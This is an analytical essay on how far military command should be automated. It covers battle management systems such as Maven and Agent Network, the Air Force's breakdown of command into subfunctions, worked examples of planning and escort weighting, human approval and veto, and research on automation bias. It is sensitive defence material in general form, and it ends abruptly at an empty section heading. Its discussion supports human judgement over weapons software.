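# How far to automate military command: battle management software and human judgement

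## What battle management software does and why armed forces want it to act

Command and control is the work by which a commander directs forces towards a goal. The commander finds out what is happening, chooses what to do about it, gives orders and checks whether they have the intended effect. A battle management system is software that shows commanders the state of a fight and helps them assign forces to tasks and direct them. Much of this software has been, in effect, a shared map with messages attached. Over the past decade or so, armed forces have paid for more ambitious software that proposes what to do next and, in some designs, begins to do it.

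In staff work, a course of action is one candidate plan for carrying out a mission, with forces, timing and routes. A staff normally works out several, compares them and presents them to the commander. The commander's intent is a short statement of purpose and desired outcome, which guides subordinates when the plan no longer fits. For example, a battalion attacked from an unexpected side will cope much better if it knows it must keep a bridge open until the division has crossed than if it knows only where to put its companies.

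### Informing, recommending, deciding, executing

Suppose a drone films four vehicles near a river crossing. Battle management software could inform, recommend, decide or execute. It informs by marking the vehicles on a map and labelling them as probable rocket launchers. It recommends by listing the aircraft and guns within reach and ranking them by time, distance and fuel. It decides if it chooses the top option itself, and executes if it then sends the order to the crew. A decision support system is software that offers information or recommendations which a person may accept or reject, so the term covers only the first two steps. The degree of automation is how much of a task the machine does, from gathering information to choosing and carrying out an action. The US Air Force has a longer list of decision functions, but these four steps are enough to start with.

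All of this applies to more than strikes. *Mission Command on Semi-Automatic* (Hennig, Schwartz and Bailey, 2017), an article in a US Army magazine, described a tool for logistics officers that would select supply routes, account for the weather and calculate the fuel needed for a given course of action.

Recommending options is closer to deciding than it sounds, because a program that shows a commander three options has already discarded all the others. An essay in Small Wars Journal (2026) argues that AI systems on US military networks "determine which data are viable and valuable" and how options reach the commander. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, similarly argues that AI redistributes the thinking among people, data, models, interfaces and institutions, as well as automating an existing process. If that is right, a person can give the final approval without having made a good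 part of the decision.

Battle management software differs from an autonomous weapon, which selects and engages a target itself. One such weapon is a munition that circles an area and dives on whichever radar it detects. The software influences whether a force attacks the radar at all, with what and when. Hennig and colleagues used the terms "autonomy at rest" for software agents and "autonomy in motion" for vehicles and robots. The separation holds only while a person must consent before the software's choice reaches a munition. Without that step, the software and the munition together do what an autonomous weapon does.

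"Cognitive battle management" is a loose label for battle management software that also reasons, recommends and acts. There is no agreed test for what qualifies, and "cognitive" is used broadly. In 2015, for example, the US Army compared "cognitive computing" for commanders to Apple's Siri and IBM's Watson. It is more useful to ask which of the four steps a product takes, and with whose consent.

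### How the design goal moved

DARPA, the US military's research agency, set out an early version of the goal in its Distributed Battle Management programme. Route Fifty's *DARPA seeks to automate battlefield decision aids* reported at the launch in early 2014 that the agency wanted software on board aircraft to recommend tasks, generate detailed execution plans and keep the workload of pilots and airborne battle managers manageable.

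A year later an Army research centre announced the Commander's Virtual Staff. The software was meant to pull data from the command post's separate systems, continually compare the situation with the commander's plan, warn when the two diverged, and lay out options with the merits of each. In the U.S. Army's *Army applies computer automation to operational decision making* (2015), Lieutenant Colonel Michael Baker said the aim was "not to make decisions, but to help commanders make better more informed decisions".

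By 2017 the same research centre had ranked ways of commanding software by how much they leave to it. At the lowest level described by Hennig and colleagues, command by directive, the user tells the software what to do at every step. Under command by plan, people specify the tasks and the software works out the details, such as a path between waypoints that avoids obstacles. Under command by intent, the software receives only an objective, such as to patrol and secure an area, and must work out how to achieve it. Hennig and colleagues treated command by intent as the highest level to aim for, but they also insisted that the commander would make the final choice of a course of action. These two commitments are in tension, because software given only an objective makes many choices that nobody puts to the commander.

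The Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System was meant to link sensors, data, decision-makers and weapons. In *AI's Power to Transform Command and Control*, Haga expected it to move people off radios and classified chat and to turn sensor data into usable information "at machine speed". This was a supplier's hope rather than a result, since Haga wrote from industry.

Project Maven, the programme that has spread furthest, began with the narrowest aim. The Pentagon started it in 2017 to find objects in drone video by computer vision. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir, a data analytics company, took over as the main contractor. Most people now use "Maven" to mean the Maven Smart System, a map-based platform that combines many sources of data. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International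 Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives the fullest public description. A user picks a target that the software has detected, compares the available aircraft or weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike from the same screen and watches the effect through the sensors. Language models let an analyst question the system in ordinary sentences and ask it for courses of action.

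Anthropic's Claude was the first such model in Maven. According to CSIS, Anthropic refused in 2026 to drop contract terms that restricted mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had been willing to let its model help commanders choose targets, but not to let it kill on its own. This is roughly the line between command software and autonomous weapons.

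The term "decision support" was already in use in 2015, but the work planned under that name is now much broader. In January, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, issued an AI strategy that includes a project named Agent Network. The project is to develop AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result.

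### Where things stand in late 2026

Maven has prevailed in the United States, at least by the numbers. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a senior Pentagon official, James Mazol, who put the number of users at about 50,000 in January and over 100,000 by September, a period that included the war in Iran. Every US combatant command was already using it in March, according to *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). A licence that took effect on 1 October opened it to the whole Marine Corps, including reserves. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) adds that the Marines have replaced their manual situation reports with a Maven application. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI chief counts "six, eight, ten" older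 systems that Maven has displaced. These figures measure access more than reliance, since a Marine who files a routine report and an officer who picks a weapon each count as one user.

Maven's formal status is less clear. On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make it a program of record, meaning an acquisition programme with its own budget line, by the end of September. His memo, which the news site DefenseScoop obtained and reported in *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), ties Maven to the Pentagon's plan to connect sensors, weapons and decision-makers across all the services. In August an official said only that the department was still evaluating "programmatic options". Sources quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) cautioned that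 the department had disclosed little about progress beyond fragmented deployments.

The more important uncertainty is whether Maven will become a platform for sharing a picture of the battle or one for command and control. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that these are "two fundamentally different things" and wanted to see which Maven would become. CSIS describes the strike order as being on the same screen as the map, so by its account part of the change to command and control has already happened. Agent Network goes further in that direction. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* lists the Pacific, Southern and European commands as partners. In *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, Tucker (2026) noted continuing concern about the power and governance of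 such agents.

NATO committed to Maven in April 2025, as Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) reported. The alliance's version reached what NATO (2026) calls "full technical operational capability" on 22 June 2026, and has security accreditation for missions as well as exercises. The word "technical" is an important qualification. In March, Vice Admiral James Morley, deputy commander of one of the alliance's operational headquarters, had told Janes (2026) that "we are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us". At the end of November, everyone in Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's operations, could use Maven. But Colonel Arnel David, who leads the rollout, complained in Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* that middle-ranking officers preferred to stay with PowerPoint.

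Ukraine uses comparable software at the front. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* opens with a brigade intelligence officer east of Bakhmut. A platform called Vezha and Avengers has tagged thousands of targets in a day's drone footage, and the officer's screen shows enemy markers with threat levels and confidence scores. The scene illustrates the kind of tool but does not measure how well it works. China's government wrote in its 2019 defence white paper that intelligent warfare was on the horizon, and its armed forces have pursued machine-supported command since. Outsiders know far less about what software Chinese headquarters use day to day.

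### The case for automating command

Supporters of automation give several reasons, and the reasons do not all reach equally far along the road from informing to executing.

The volume of data is the oldest reason for wanting this software and the hardest to dispute. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. US drones over Iraq and Afghanistan recorded video that nobody watched. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalled that people spent about 97 percent of their time getting the data together and 3 percent analysing it. Colonel David made the same complaint for NATO, in a speech that AFCEA (2026) covered, saying, "We're drowning with data, but we're starving for wisdom and strategic insight". This is a strong argument for software that searches,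 sorts and flags data, but it gives no reason to let software make decisions.

The argument from staff size only supports software that makes recommendations. The Army's 2015 announcement said battalion commanders were unhappy with how many systems they had to consult and how much data they had to combine in their heads. Advocates' favorite figure comes from exercises of the US 18th Airborne Corps in 2023 and 2024. According to an assessment that CSIS quotes, about 20 people with Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than two thousand. This is impressive if it holds up, but it compares an exercise with a war. A cell with a hundredth of the people also has far fewer people to notice a wrong target. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but the staffing comparison cannot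 show that because it only concerns efficiency.

The strongest reason for letting software act is speed against an opponent. The Army wanted the Commander's Virtual Staff so that its forces could see, decide and act faster than the enemy. CSIS, citing Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, reports an unnamed US intelligence official's claim that computer vision increased targeting speed tenfold and language models increased it a further fivefold. Software may also speed up planning. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025) examines COA-GPT, an experimental system that generates several courses of action for a staff to consider, and sees benefits for tempo and workload but warns against overreliance. The Air Force has since run its own experiments with machine-generated plans. As the software gets faster, human checking accounts for more of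 the remaining delay, and the pressure to shorten the check grows. How much the delay matters depends on the task. Seconds may be decisive when defending a ship against a missile, but seldom when choosing where a division should cross a river next week.

Armed forces also want software that can act when communications fail. DARPA justified Distributed Battle Management partly on the ground that an enemy could degrade or cut the links needed for coordination, while existing planning algorithms were designed on the assumption that the links would hold. If headquarters cannot reach an aircraft, it cannot approve the aircraft's actions, and the crew or software on board must plan without it. This is probably the best argument for software that executes without approval. However, DARPA's programme aimed at decision aids for the crews in the aircraft, who could still be asked for approval. Armies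 also have an older remedy, which is to tell subordinates the commander's intent and trust them to act on it. Software can replace those subordinates only to the extent that it can apply an intent to a situation its designers did not foresee.

Armed forces also want the software because people make mistakes under stress. At a public demonstration quoted in DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026), Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, traced Maven's origins to the state of analysts who stared at video for 16 hours a day: "They get lazy, they get tired, they get distracted, they miss things." That is a fair description of the work as it was, but tired analysts are still involved, because they now have to check the software. *AI for Military Decision Making* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that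 people may rely on decision support because it seems easy to use, and that this can lead to poor decisions in extreme situations.

### What an approval is worth

Armed forces usually answer such worries by pointing to a person who must consent, in one of two ways. With approval before action, commonly called "human in the loop", the machine may act only after a person agrees. The software proposes a strike on the four vehicles at the crossing, and nothing happens until an officer approves it, so a distracted officer delays the strike. With a veto, or "human on the loop", the machine acts unless a person stops it in time. The software announces that it will send a second drone to the crossing in sixty seconds, and the drone goes if nobody objects, even if the officer was just distracted.

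Either arrangement works only as well as the person uses it, and people can rely on the software too much or too little. Automation bias is relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants, by following wrong advice or missing what it did not flag. For example, an analyst might accept the label "rocket launcher" when the video shows a timber lorry, or overlook a tank under the trees because the software drew no box around it. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's good advice. A supply officer who once saw the route planner send a convoy down a flooded road might go back to planning by hand, and the convoys would then arrive later than they would have with the planner.

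Another difficulty is that software can produce recommendations faster than staff can check them. Review capacity is the number of recommendations a staff can properly check in a given time. An officer who needs ten minutes for each can check six an hour, while software that offers target options within seconds can produce many more. Osborn, writing on the US Army's AI-enabled command and control, quotes a vice president of the defence electronics supplier Curtiss-Wright asking how to limit information to a rate at which "the human can consume things".

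The central question is when approving a recommendation stops being a judgement. The strategist M.L.R. Smith's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (Military Strategy Magazine, 2026) separates judgement from intelligence, which it defines as the capacity to acquire, organise and reason from information. Machines are making intelligence in this sense abundant, and Smith leaves open whether they might one day exercise judgement too. A more modest test is enough for an officer at a screen. An approval is a judgement if the officer had the information, time and authority to refuse, and would have refused a bad recommendation. Much of the debate about meaningful human control (the demand that people understand, can influence and answer for a system's use of force) is about how much of this to require. The test is hard to apply because considered and reflexive approvals leave the same entry in the log. Telling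 them apart requires knowing how long the officer looked, what was on the screen, and what happens when the recommendation is wrong.

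## Dividing a commander's work into tasks for software and tasks for people

The choices that come before an officer's approval include how to read the orders, which objects on the map deserve attention and which of the available forces to consider. An armed force that wants software to make some of these choices must first list them. The US Air Force has spent nearly five years doing so.

### The Transformational Model

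In January 2022 Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall asked a team working on the Advanced Battle Management System for specific, measurable improvements to command and control. Brigadier General Daniel Clayton, by then the team's leader, recalled in the Mitchell Institute's *Fireside Chat* (2024) that both words had official definitions but that the services practised command and control very differently. The team therefore began by breaking the work into its parts.

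The Transformational Model for Decision Advantage divides command and control into 52 subfunctions, each describing one kind of choice and the information a person needs to make it. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*, they fall into four areas: battle command, battle planning, battle analysis and battle management. Battle management has 13 subfunctions. The Department of the Air Force's *Request for Information (RFI) Transformational Model* (2024) describes the model as a set of functional models in a standard engineering notation, so some press accounts are misleading when they call it an AI. Companies write separate programs for individual subfunctions.

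Colonel Jonathan Zall, who developed the model, did not want to copy present practice, so his team modelled what battle management "must do". DefenseScoop's *Air Force develops new model for battle management to underpin requirements* reported that analysts who had observed air headquarters in the Pacific and Europe could describe the process but could not tell whether it was good. The list is therefore a proposal about how command should work. It already influences training as well as software, since trainee air battle managers learn the 13 subfunctions, Clayton told Air & Space Forces Magazine.

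Public accounts name at least eight of them. AFCEA's *Air Force Pursues ABMS Modeling Effort* lists "parse order and plans", "search domain" and "apply priorities", and DefenseScoop adds coordination and collaboration, and situational understanding. The Air Force has concentrated its experiments on three more, "perceive actionable entity", "match effectors" and "generate battle courses of action", and has explained these at some length. Public accounts give little more than the names of the other five.

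Suppose a battle manager has one free armed aircraft and two requests for an escort, one from a supply convoy driving to the front and one from a flight about to carry wounded soldiers to the rear. Parsing orders and plans turns the day's order into items a program can use: keep the front supplied, get the wounded out, keep aircraft south of a certain line. Searching the domain means going through radar and drone data, which here show enemy drones near the road and an enemy fighter patrol near the flight path. To improve situational understanding, a person or program must work out how these tracks are related, for example that the drones are probably looking for the convoy.

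Perceiving an actionable entity means determining which actions towards it are possible, permissible and desirable, whether the action is a strike, a rescue or a resupply. This is the official definition, given by Henley (2025) in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. The entity can be friendly or hostile. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* says it can also be an event or a relationship. Here the convoy and the flight are both actionable entities, and the action is to protect them.

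An effector is any unit or weapon that can bring about the wanted effect. The tender for a matching tool, posted on BidNet Direct, requires software that identifies which units are able and permitted to achieve the effect, ranks them and shows how uncertain the ranking is. In the example, a jamming aircraft is too far away and a ground battery cannot keep up with the trucks, so the only armed aircraft is left for both jobs. Applying priorities determines which job gets the aircraft. Generating battle courses of action adds the take-off time, route and refuelling. Coordination and collaboration get the plan to the convoy commander, the crews and the gunners who must not shoot at the escort.

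The main output of the matching tool in the tender is a partially ordered set, a ranking in which some pairs of options may have no order between them. If one aircraft would arrive sooner than another and with more fuel, it ranks higher. If it would arrive sooner but with less fuel, neither ranks higher until someone decides how many minutes a tonne of fuel is worth.

In May 2026 the Air Force ran software tools in sequence to identify entities, match capabilities to them and generate courses of action. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reported that different companies had built the tools in each chain and that an "orchestrator" from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them. A chain like this also passes on omissions. If the first tool does not mark the convoy as something to act on, the second will not match an escort to it, and the commander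 will receive several plans that look complete but omit the convoy.

### Can command be specified?

In *Air Force plans to add ‘science’ to the ‘art’ of war*, Brown reports Zall's complaint that calling battle management an art ends a conversation to which science could contribute. Zall grants that there is no "mathematical solution for war", but wants to find out which tasks suit machines and which need people.

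In the first 12 hours of a war in the Pacific, people at a single base might face tens of thousands of planning and battle management decisions. Clayton argues that all of them would fit into one of 25 subfunctions, the 13 for battle management and another 12 for planning. But being able to classify every decision does not show that software can make any of them.

Brigadier General Luke Cropsey, who ran the Air Force's purchasing of command systems, argued at the same Mitchell Institute event that war is now complex rather than deterministic, because the same input can produce different results. He said designers should therefore "thin slice" the problem until each person faces one decision that matters, and let the system handle the rest. But if results depend on how the parts interact, each decision can be right on its own and the overall plan can still be wrong. For example, the best aircraft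 to assign to the convoy may be the one that tomorrow's plan depends on.

The practical argument, that defined tasks make software easier to compare and check, is more convincing. Brigadier General Jeff Valenzia told DefenseScoop that the Air Force had been treating the subfunctions as black boxes, without knowing how they interact. The Department of the Air Force wanted an "unambiguous, quantitative, and robust" definition so that it could compare systems function by function. An order to improve command and control is so broad that a company can sell almost anything to fill it, but if the order is to rank escorts for a given convoy, other people can see when the company gets it wrong.

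By contrast, the Mitchell Institute (2021) took the older view that command and control is "predominantly a human endeavor" that technology could assist but not yet replace. That judgment allowed for technology to advance, and software has improved enormously since. A pamphlet from TRADOC, the US Army's training and doctrine command, gives a reason that better software may not remove. It says that understanding a situation means interpreting information in light of the mission, the higher commander's intent and the end the commander has in mind. Two parts of that work are hard to specify, framing the problem and weighing purposes against each other. For example, a commander with one aircraft and two movements to protect could ask how to protect both, or why both are moving at the same hour. If a program starts by parsing the order, someone has already chosen which question to answer.

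Zall assigns computation to machines and decisions that need moral judgement to people, but a single subfunction in the model often requires both. One subfunction, for example, covers what is "possible, permissible, and desirable". Whether the aircraft can reach the convoy depends on fuel and distance. Whether it may go there depends on rules, which sometimes need interpreting, and whether it should go depends on what the force is trying to achieve. Software bought to perform the whole subfunction would therefore take on some of the judgement as well as the calculation.

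The objection also has a social version. In *Re-Envisioning Command and Control*, a US Army vision paper, McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues (2024) note that staffs repeat themselves, rephrase orders and think aloud in groups, and propose that these habits evolved to help people under stress understand the situation in the same way and trust each other. If so, engineers who see only duplicated work and automate it may weaken that shared understanding and trust.

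Software should still do much of a battle manager's job, such as looking up which tanker is where. The Air Force is also moving towards harder problems. Colonel John Ohlund, who now directs the team, says in Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the experiments are turning to ambiguous problems where people must weigh trade-offs and "there is no perfect answer". Defining such a task unambiguously will not settle which answer to prefer.

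### From an order to a plan

Plan-generating software mostly combines three techniques: optimisation, rules and language models.

An optimiser scores each option and searches for the combination with the highest total that breaks no constraint. A person can do this on paper for one aircraft, but nobody can list all the combinations for dozens of aircraft and hundreds of missions. *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control* (Walsh, Menthe and colleagues, 2021), a study by the research organisation RAND, compared two approaches to planning air attacks. A mixed-integer program looks for the best assignment overall. A greedy heuristic takes the best single pairing, then the best of what remains, and so on, which is usually quicker but can produce a worse plan. Suppose aircraft A would score 10 on the first mission or 9 on the second, while aircraft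 B can fly only the first and would score 8. The greedy method sends A on the first mission, leaves B idle and scores 10. Sending A on the second and B on the first scores 17.

The missions in RAND's planning problem had "notional utilities", values chosen for the test. In a war, planners need real values, which no algorithm supplies.

Rules exclude options or fill gaps in information. A rule may forbid a route over a hospital or require a fuel reserve, and a reviewer can trace its effect. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026), a paper by South Korean defence researchers, describes using knowledge of enemy doctrine to fill in what sensors have missed. Enemy command posts, for example, tend to stand on high ground along the main axis of attack, and artillery behind hills. The software starts from a template of these typical positions,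 fits it to the terrain and the units observed so far, and estimates where the unseen units are. The map shows observed units in solid lines and estimated ones in dashed lines. Staff who stop noticing the difference may plan against units that do not exist.

Language models came into planning because orders are text. COA-GPT, the experimental system mentioned earlier, set the pattern: a language model drafts courses of action from a description of the mission, and then revises them after a simulation or a comment from a person. The design by Park and colleagues extends the pattern to the whole planning process, though it is a blueprint and not a working system. It goes roughly like this:

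1. A language model reads the higher headquarters' order and extracts the tasks, the purpose and the constraints.
2. Other programs combine map layers, weather and sensor reports into a picture of the ground and the enemy, and predict what the enemy will probably do.
3. The software generates candidate plans. In the paper's example a battalion must take Hill 500 and Route 1 from a defender holding the ridges.
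4. A simulated wargame plays each candidate against the most likely enemy plan and scores it for probability of success, expected losses and reliability.
5. The commander sees the scores, with an explanation of where each plan gains or loses, and chooses.

Much judgement goes into the plans before the commander chooses one. Orders contain explicit tasks but also imply others. An order to take a hill, for example, may imply securing the road that leads to it. Park and colleagues define implied tasks as ones the commander identifies by their own judgement, and then propose that a language model extract them from the order. A model can suggest plausible tasks, but they may not be the ones this commander would have identified, because by definition the text does not state them all. The wargame also tests each plan against the enemy's most likely move, so a plan can score well and still fail against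 a less likely but more dangerous one. The wargame model learns from plans labelled optimal on the basis of expert opinion, doctrine and past battles, so it reproduces earlier judgements about what makes a plan good.

People can ask the software to change a draft plan. McDowell and colleagues imagine staff who state an objective, correct a route ("approach from the opposite direction to avoid being seen"), forbid flying below a certain height, or give more weight to seizing an enemy asset or to keeping people and equipment out of danger. The software would redraft after each comment. Changing a weight has a wider effect than correcting the route in one plan, because it alters how the software ranks every plan.

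Their paper also includes a fictional major whose communications the enemy is jamming. The software lists three plans in order of expected success, and the major studies only the first two because their success rates are much higher. This is sensible under fire, but the designer effectively ruled out the third plan by choosing to sort the list by success rate instead of casualties.

### Matching the method to the problem

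The Air Force Research Laboratory asked RAND in 2019 where AI would help in command and control. Walsh and colleagues describe a command problem by ten characteristics and an AI method by its capabilities, such as computational efficiency. An expert panel then judged, over three rounds, how the capabilities match the characteristics. The researchers tried this framework on air attack planning, sensor management and the rescue of isolated personnel.

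The definitions are concrete. Operational tempo, for example, is a rate, such as a new plan "within four hours or less", rather than a label like "high". The rate of environment change is the time until the situation has changed so much that past tactics and learning are out of date. Problem complexity refers to the average case, although computer scientists more often study the worst case. The ten characteristics apply to the escort roughly as follows.

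| Characteristic | In the escort problem |
|---|---|
| Operational tempo | Minutes, because both movements are about to be exposed |
| Rate of environment change | Loss estimates hold until the enemy changes its tactics or moves its defences |
| Problem complexity | Trivial for one aircraft, much harder for a whole day's missions |
| Reducibility | Good, unless other missions need the same tanker |
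| Data availability | Few past escorts against this enemy |
| Environmental clutter | Civilian aircraft and decoys among the tracks |
| Clarity of goals | Poor: nobody has said how the convoy compares with the flight |
| Randomness of outcomes | High: the enemy may shoot down even an escorted flight |
| Incomplete information | Some enemy aircraft are out of sight |
| Risks and benefits | Lives in both cases |

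Walsh and colleagues rated chess on the same scales, and the comparison helps explain why a program that beats every grandmaster may be useless to an air planner. Both chess players see the whole board, and everyone agrees on what counts as winning.

Most rows of the table help an engineer to choose a method. Scarce data count against methods that need thousands of past cases, and decisions due within minutes rule out a solver that runs all night. Changing the method does not help when goals are unclear, because an optimiser runs equally well on carefully justified weights and on placeholders. The framework also needs updating, because it rated methods such as mixed-integer programs and AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, but not the language models that now draft plans.

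### One aircraft, two requests

The escort problem is small enough to solve completely. Without an escort the convoy has a 0.60 chance of arriving safely, and with one 0.90. The flight's chance rises from 0.80 to 0.95. Let w1 be the value that someone has placed on the convoy's safe arrival, and w2 the value of the flight's. The expected value of each choice is then:

- escort the convoy: 0.90·w1 + 0.80·w2
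- escort the flight: 0.60·w1 + 0.95·w2

The software picks the flight only if 0.15·w2 exceeds 0.30·w1, that is, if w2 is more than twice w1.

With equal weights, the convoy gets the aircraft because an escort improves its chances by twice as much as the flight's. The flight would need more than double the convoy's weight to get the aircraft, and radar data can't determine whether it deserves that. If the weights count people, with 40 in the convoy and 70 on the flight, escorting the convoy brings an average of 12 more people through safely, against 10.5 for the flight, so the convoy still gets the aircraft. With 90 people on the flight, its figure rises to 13.5 and it gets the aircraft instead. If the weights count tonnes of ammunition delivered, the wounded never get an escort.

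Choosing the values of w1 and w2 is the moral judgement in the problem, and the officer at the screen may never see them. A planning staff may have entered them weeks earlier, in another phase of the campaign. Zall told DefenseScoop that the goal was a set of services working "behind the glass", mostly out of the battle manager's sight, that supply a rich set of options.

Constraints can decide the matter before the program applies the weights. If aircraft must stay south of a line and the flight path crosses it, the program drops the flight as an option, however large w2 is, so whoever drew the line made the choice. People also estimate the probabilities. If the flight's true chance without an escort is 0.70 and not 0.80, the escort adds 0.25, and the program chooses the flight once w2 exceeds 1.2 times w1. An analyst who relies on last month's loss figures may therefore set the threshold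 at 2 or at 1.2 without taking any view on whose life matters more.

Some writers want judgement to move in this direction. *Decision Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering*, published by INSS, a research institute of the US National Defense University, argues that legal and ethical limits work better when designers build them into a model's objectives, and that people should influence a decision throughout its life rather than at a single point. This has some merit, because planners can debate a weight for days and take a lawyer's advice, which nobody can do in two minutes at a screen, and the weight then applies the same way at any hour. But the people who set the weight never saw this convoy. Limits can also change. According to Henley, the Air Force's designers altered the rules of engagement midway through a 2026 exercise because that happens in real wars. Software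 still using the old rules would continue to offer plans that were no longer lawful, or hide plans that had become lawful.

So far the program has had a variable for every relevant fact. But suppose the convoy could wait at a depot for two hours without harming the front, and the aircraft would be back from escorting the flight by then. Both movements would have an escort, and the expected value would be 0.90·w1 + 0.95·w2, which is higher than that of either of the software's options for any positive weights. The program treats the convoy's departure as fixed, so adjusting w1 and w2 cannot add this better plan to its list. Park and colleagues write that current AI can generate "all possible CoA options", which can only mean all the options the program can represent.

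A missing fact about value is easier to repair than a missing option. If the flight is also carrying an envoy to ceasefire talks, somebody can raise w2, provided they know about the envoy and the software lets them. To find a missing option, someone has to question the problem as stated, perhaps by phoning the convoy commander to ask whether the trucks have to leave now.

Whether a fact becomes a variable in the software depends partly on how easy it is to model. DARPA's *Improving Battle Planning Through AI* asks companies for simplified models that concentrate on the objectives and the physics of moving platforms and effectors. Speed, range and fuel are easier to include in such a model than a depot commander's willingness to hold the trucks. If the model left that willingness out, its recommendation would still look complete, and an officer who checked the arithmetic would find no mistake.

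## Choosing how much to automate each task

Once an armed force has listed its command tasks, it has to choose how much to automate each one. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have argued since the 1970s about how to make that choice.

### Scales and stages

The best-known tool comes from work on the seabed. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. Their scale for dividing a decision between operator and computer has ten steps, roughly as follows:

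1. The person does everything without help.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts and then informs the person.
8. It acts and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts and informs the person only if its program calls for that.
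10. It decides and acts without regard to the person.

Approval before action is step 5 and a veto is step 6. From step 7 upwards the person has no say before the action, so those steps are all forms of full delegation and differ mainly in what the person learns afterwards. The numbers rank the steps but don't measure how much they differ. If the person doesn't respond, the system does nothing at step 5 but goes ahead at step 6. Step 6 also covers both a two-second veto window and a two-day one.

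A single scale is also of little use for describing software that never chooses anything, such as a program that merges radar tracks into one picture. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers set the degree of automation separately for each stage. Software might assess the threat to the convoy by itself while a person picks the escort, or a person might assess the threat and then trigger an automatic dispatch. In the terms used earlier, informing covers gathering and analysing information, recommending is a lower degree of automation in choosing an action, and deciding is a higher one.

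In their method, designers choose a provisional degree of automation for each stage and consider how it would affect the person. They look at mental workload, complacency (no longer checking a machine because it is usually right), the decay of skills, and situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. This narrows the range of acceptable degrees. Designers then consider how reliable the machine is and how serious the consequences of a wrong action would be, and repeat the process if necessary. Considering the person first is sensible, because a cheap and reliable machine can still be a bad choice if nobody can take over from it. But the method doesn't specify how to trade one factor for another, for example how much situation awareness an air force should give up to get a plan ten minutes sooner.

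### What a higher degree costs

More automation is expected to improve results while the machine works and worsen them when it fails. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because the higher the tree, the harder it falls. The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise and defend it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020); three of them had worked on the meta-analysis.

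Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation on the same task, such as finding faults in a process plant or supervising drones. The researchers ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by result, then computed Kendall's tau, a measure of the correlation between the two rankings. Tau is +1 if every step up in automation goes with a higher score, −1 if every step up goes with a lower one, and 0 if there is no relation.

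| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the machine works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after the machine breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload reported by the person | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

All four averages are in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts, and the result for routine performance is much firmer than the others. On the other measures, results vary a good deal between experiments. For example, two of the eleven experiments found that awareness improved with automation, and four found no effect.

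The most useful finding for command software comes from six experiments that compared automation that only analyses a situation with automation that also chooses an action. Among these, the correlation rose to +0.68 for routine performance and fell to −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The proposed explanation is that people who must choose an action keep track of the situation so they can choose well, and lose that reason when the machine chooses for them. On this account, software that assesses the threat to a convoy is fairly safe to rely on, but software that also picks the escort is riskier.

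This is plausible, but the −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. Only two of the six experiments measured what happened after a breakdown, and overlapping teams in Berlin ran both. "Breakdown" also meant that the machine stopped and the person carried on by hand, whereas command software is more likely to keep running and produce a bad plan that looks good.

A rank correlation also does not measure the size of a loss. Suppose that automating a choice gains an amount b each time the machine is right and adds a loss L each time it is wrong. Automation is then a net benefit only if the machine's error rate is below b/(b + L). If L is 50 times b, the limit is one error in 51 decisions. The meta-analysis suggests that L grows with the degree of automation, but it does not measure by how much.

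*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep operators involved, and some researchers had hoped these levels would be safe. The pooled results did not reveal a level below which automation had no drawbacks, but they support the narrower advice to leave people some part in choosing and acting if they may have to take over.

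### Whether the trade-off holds for experts

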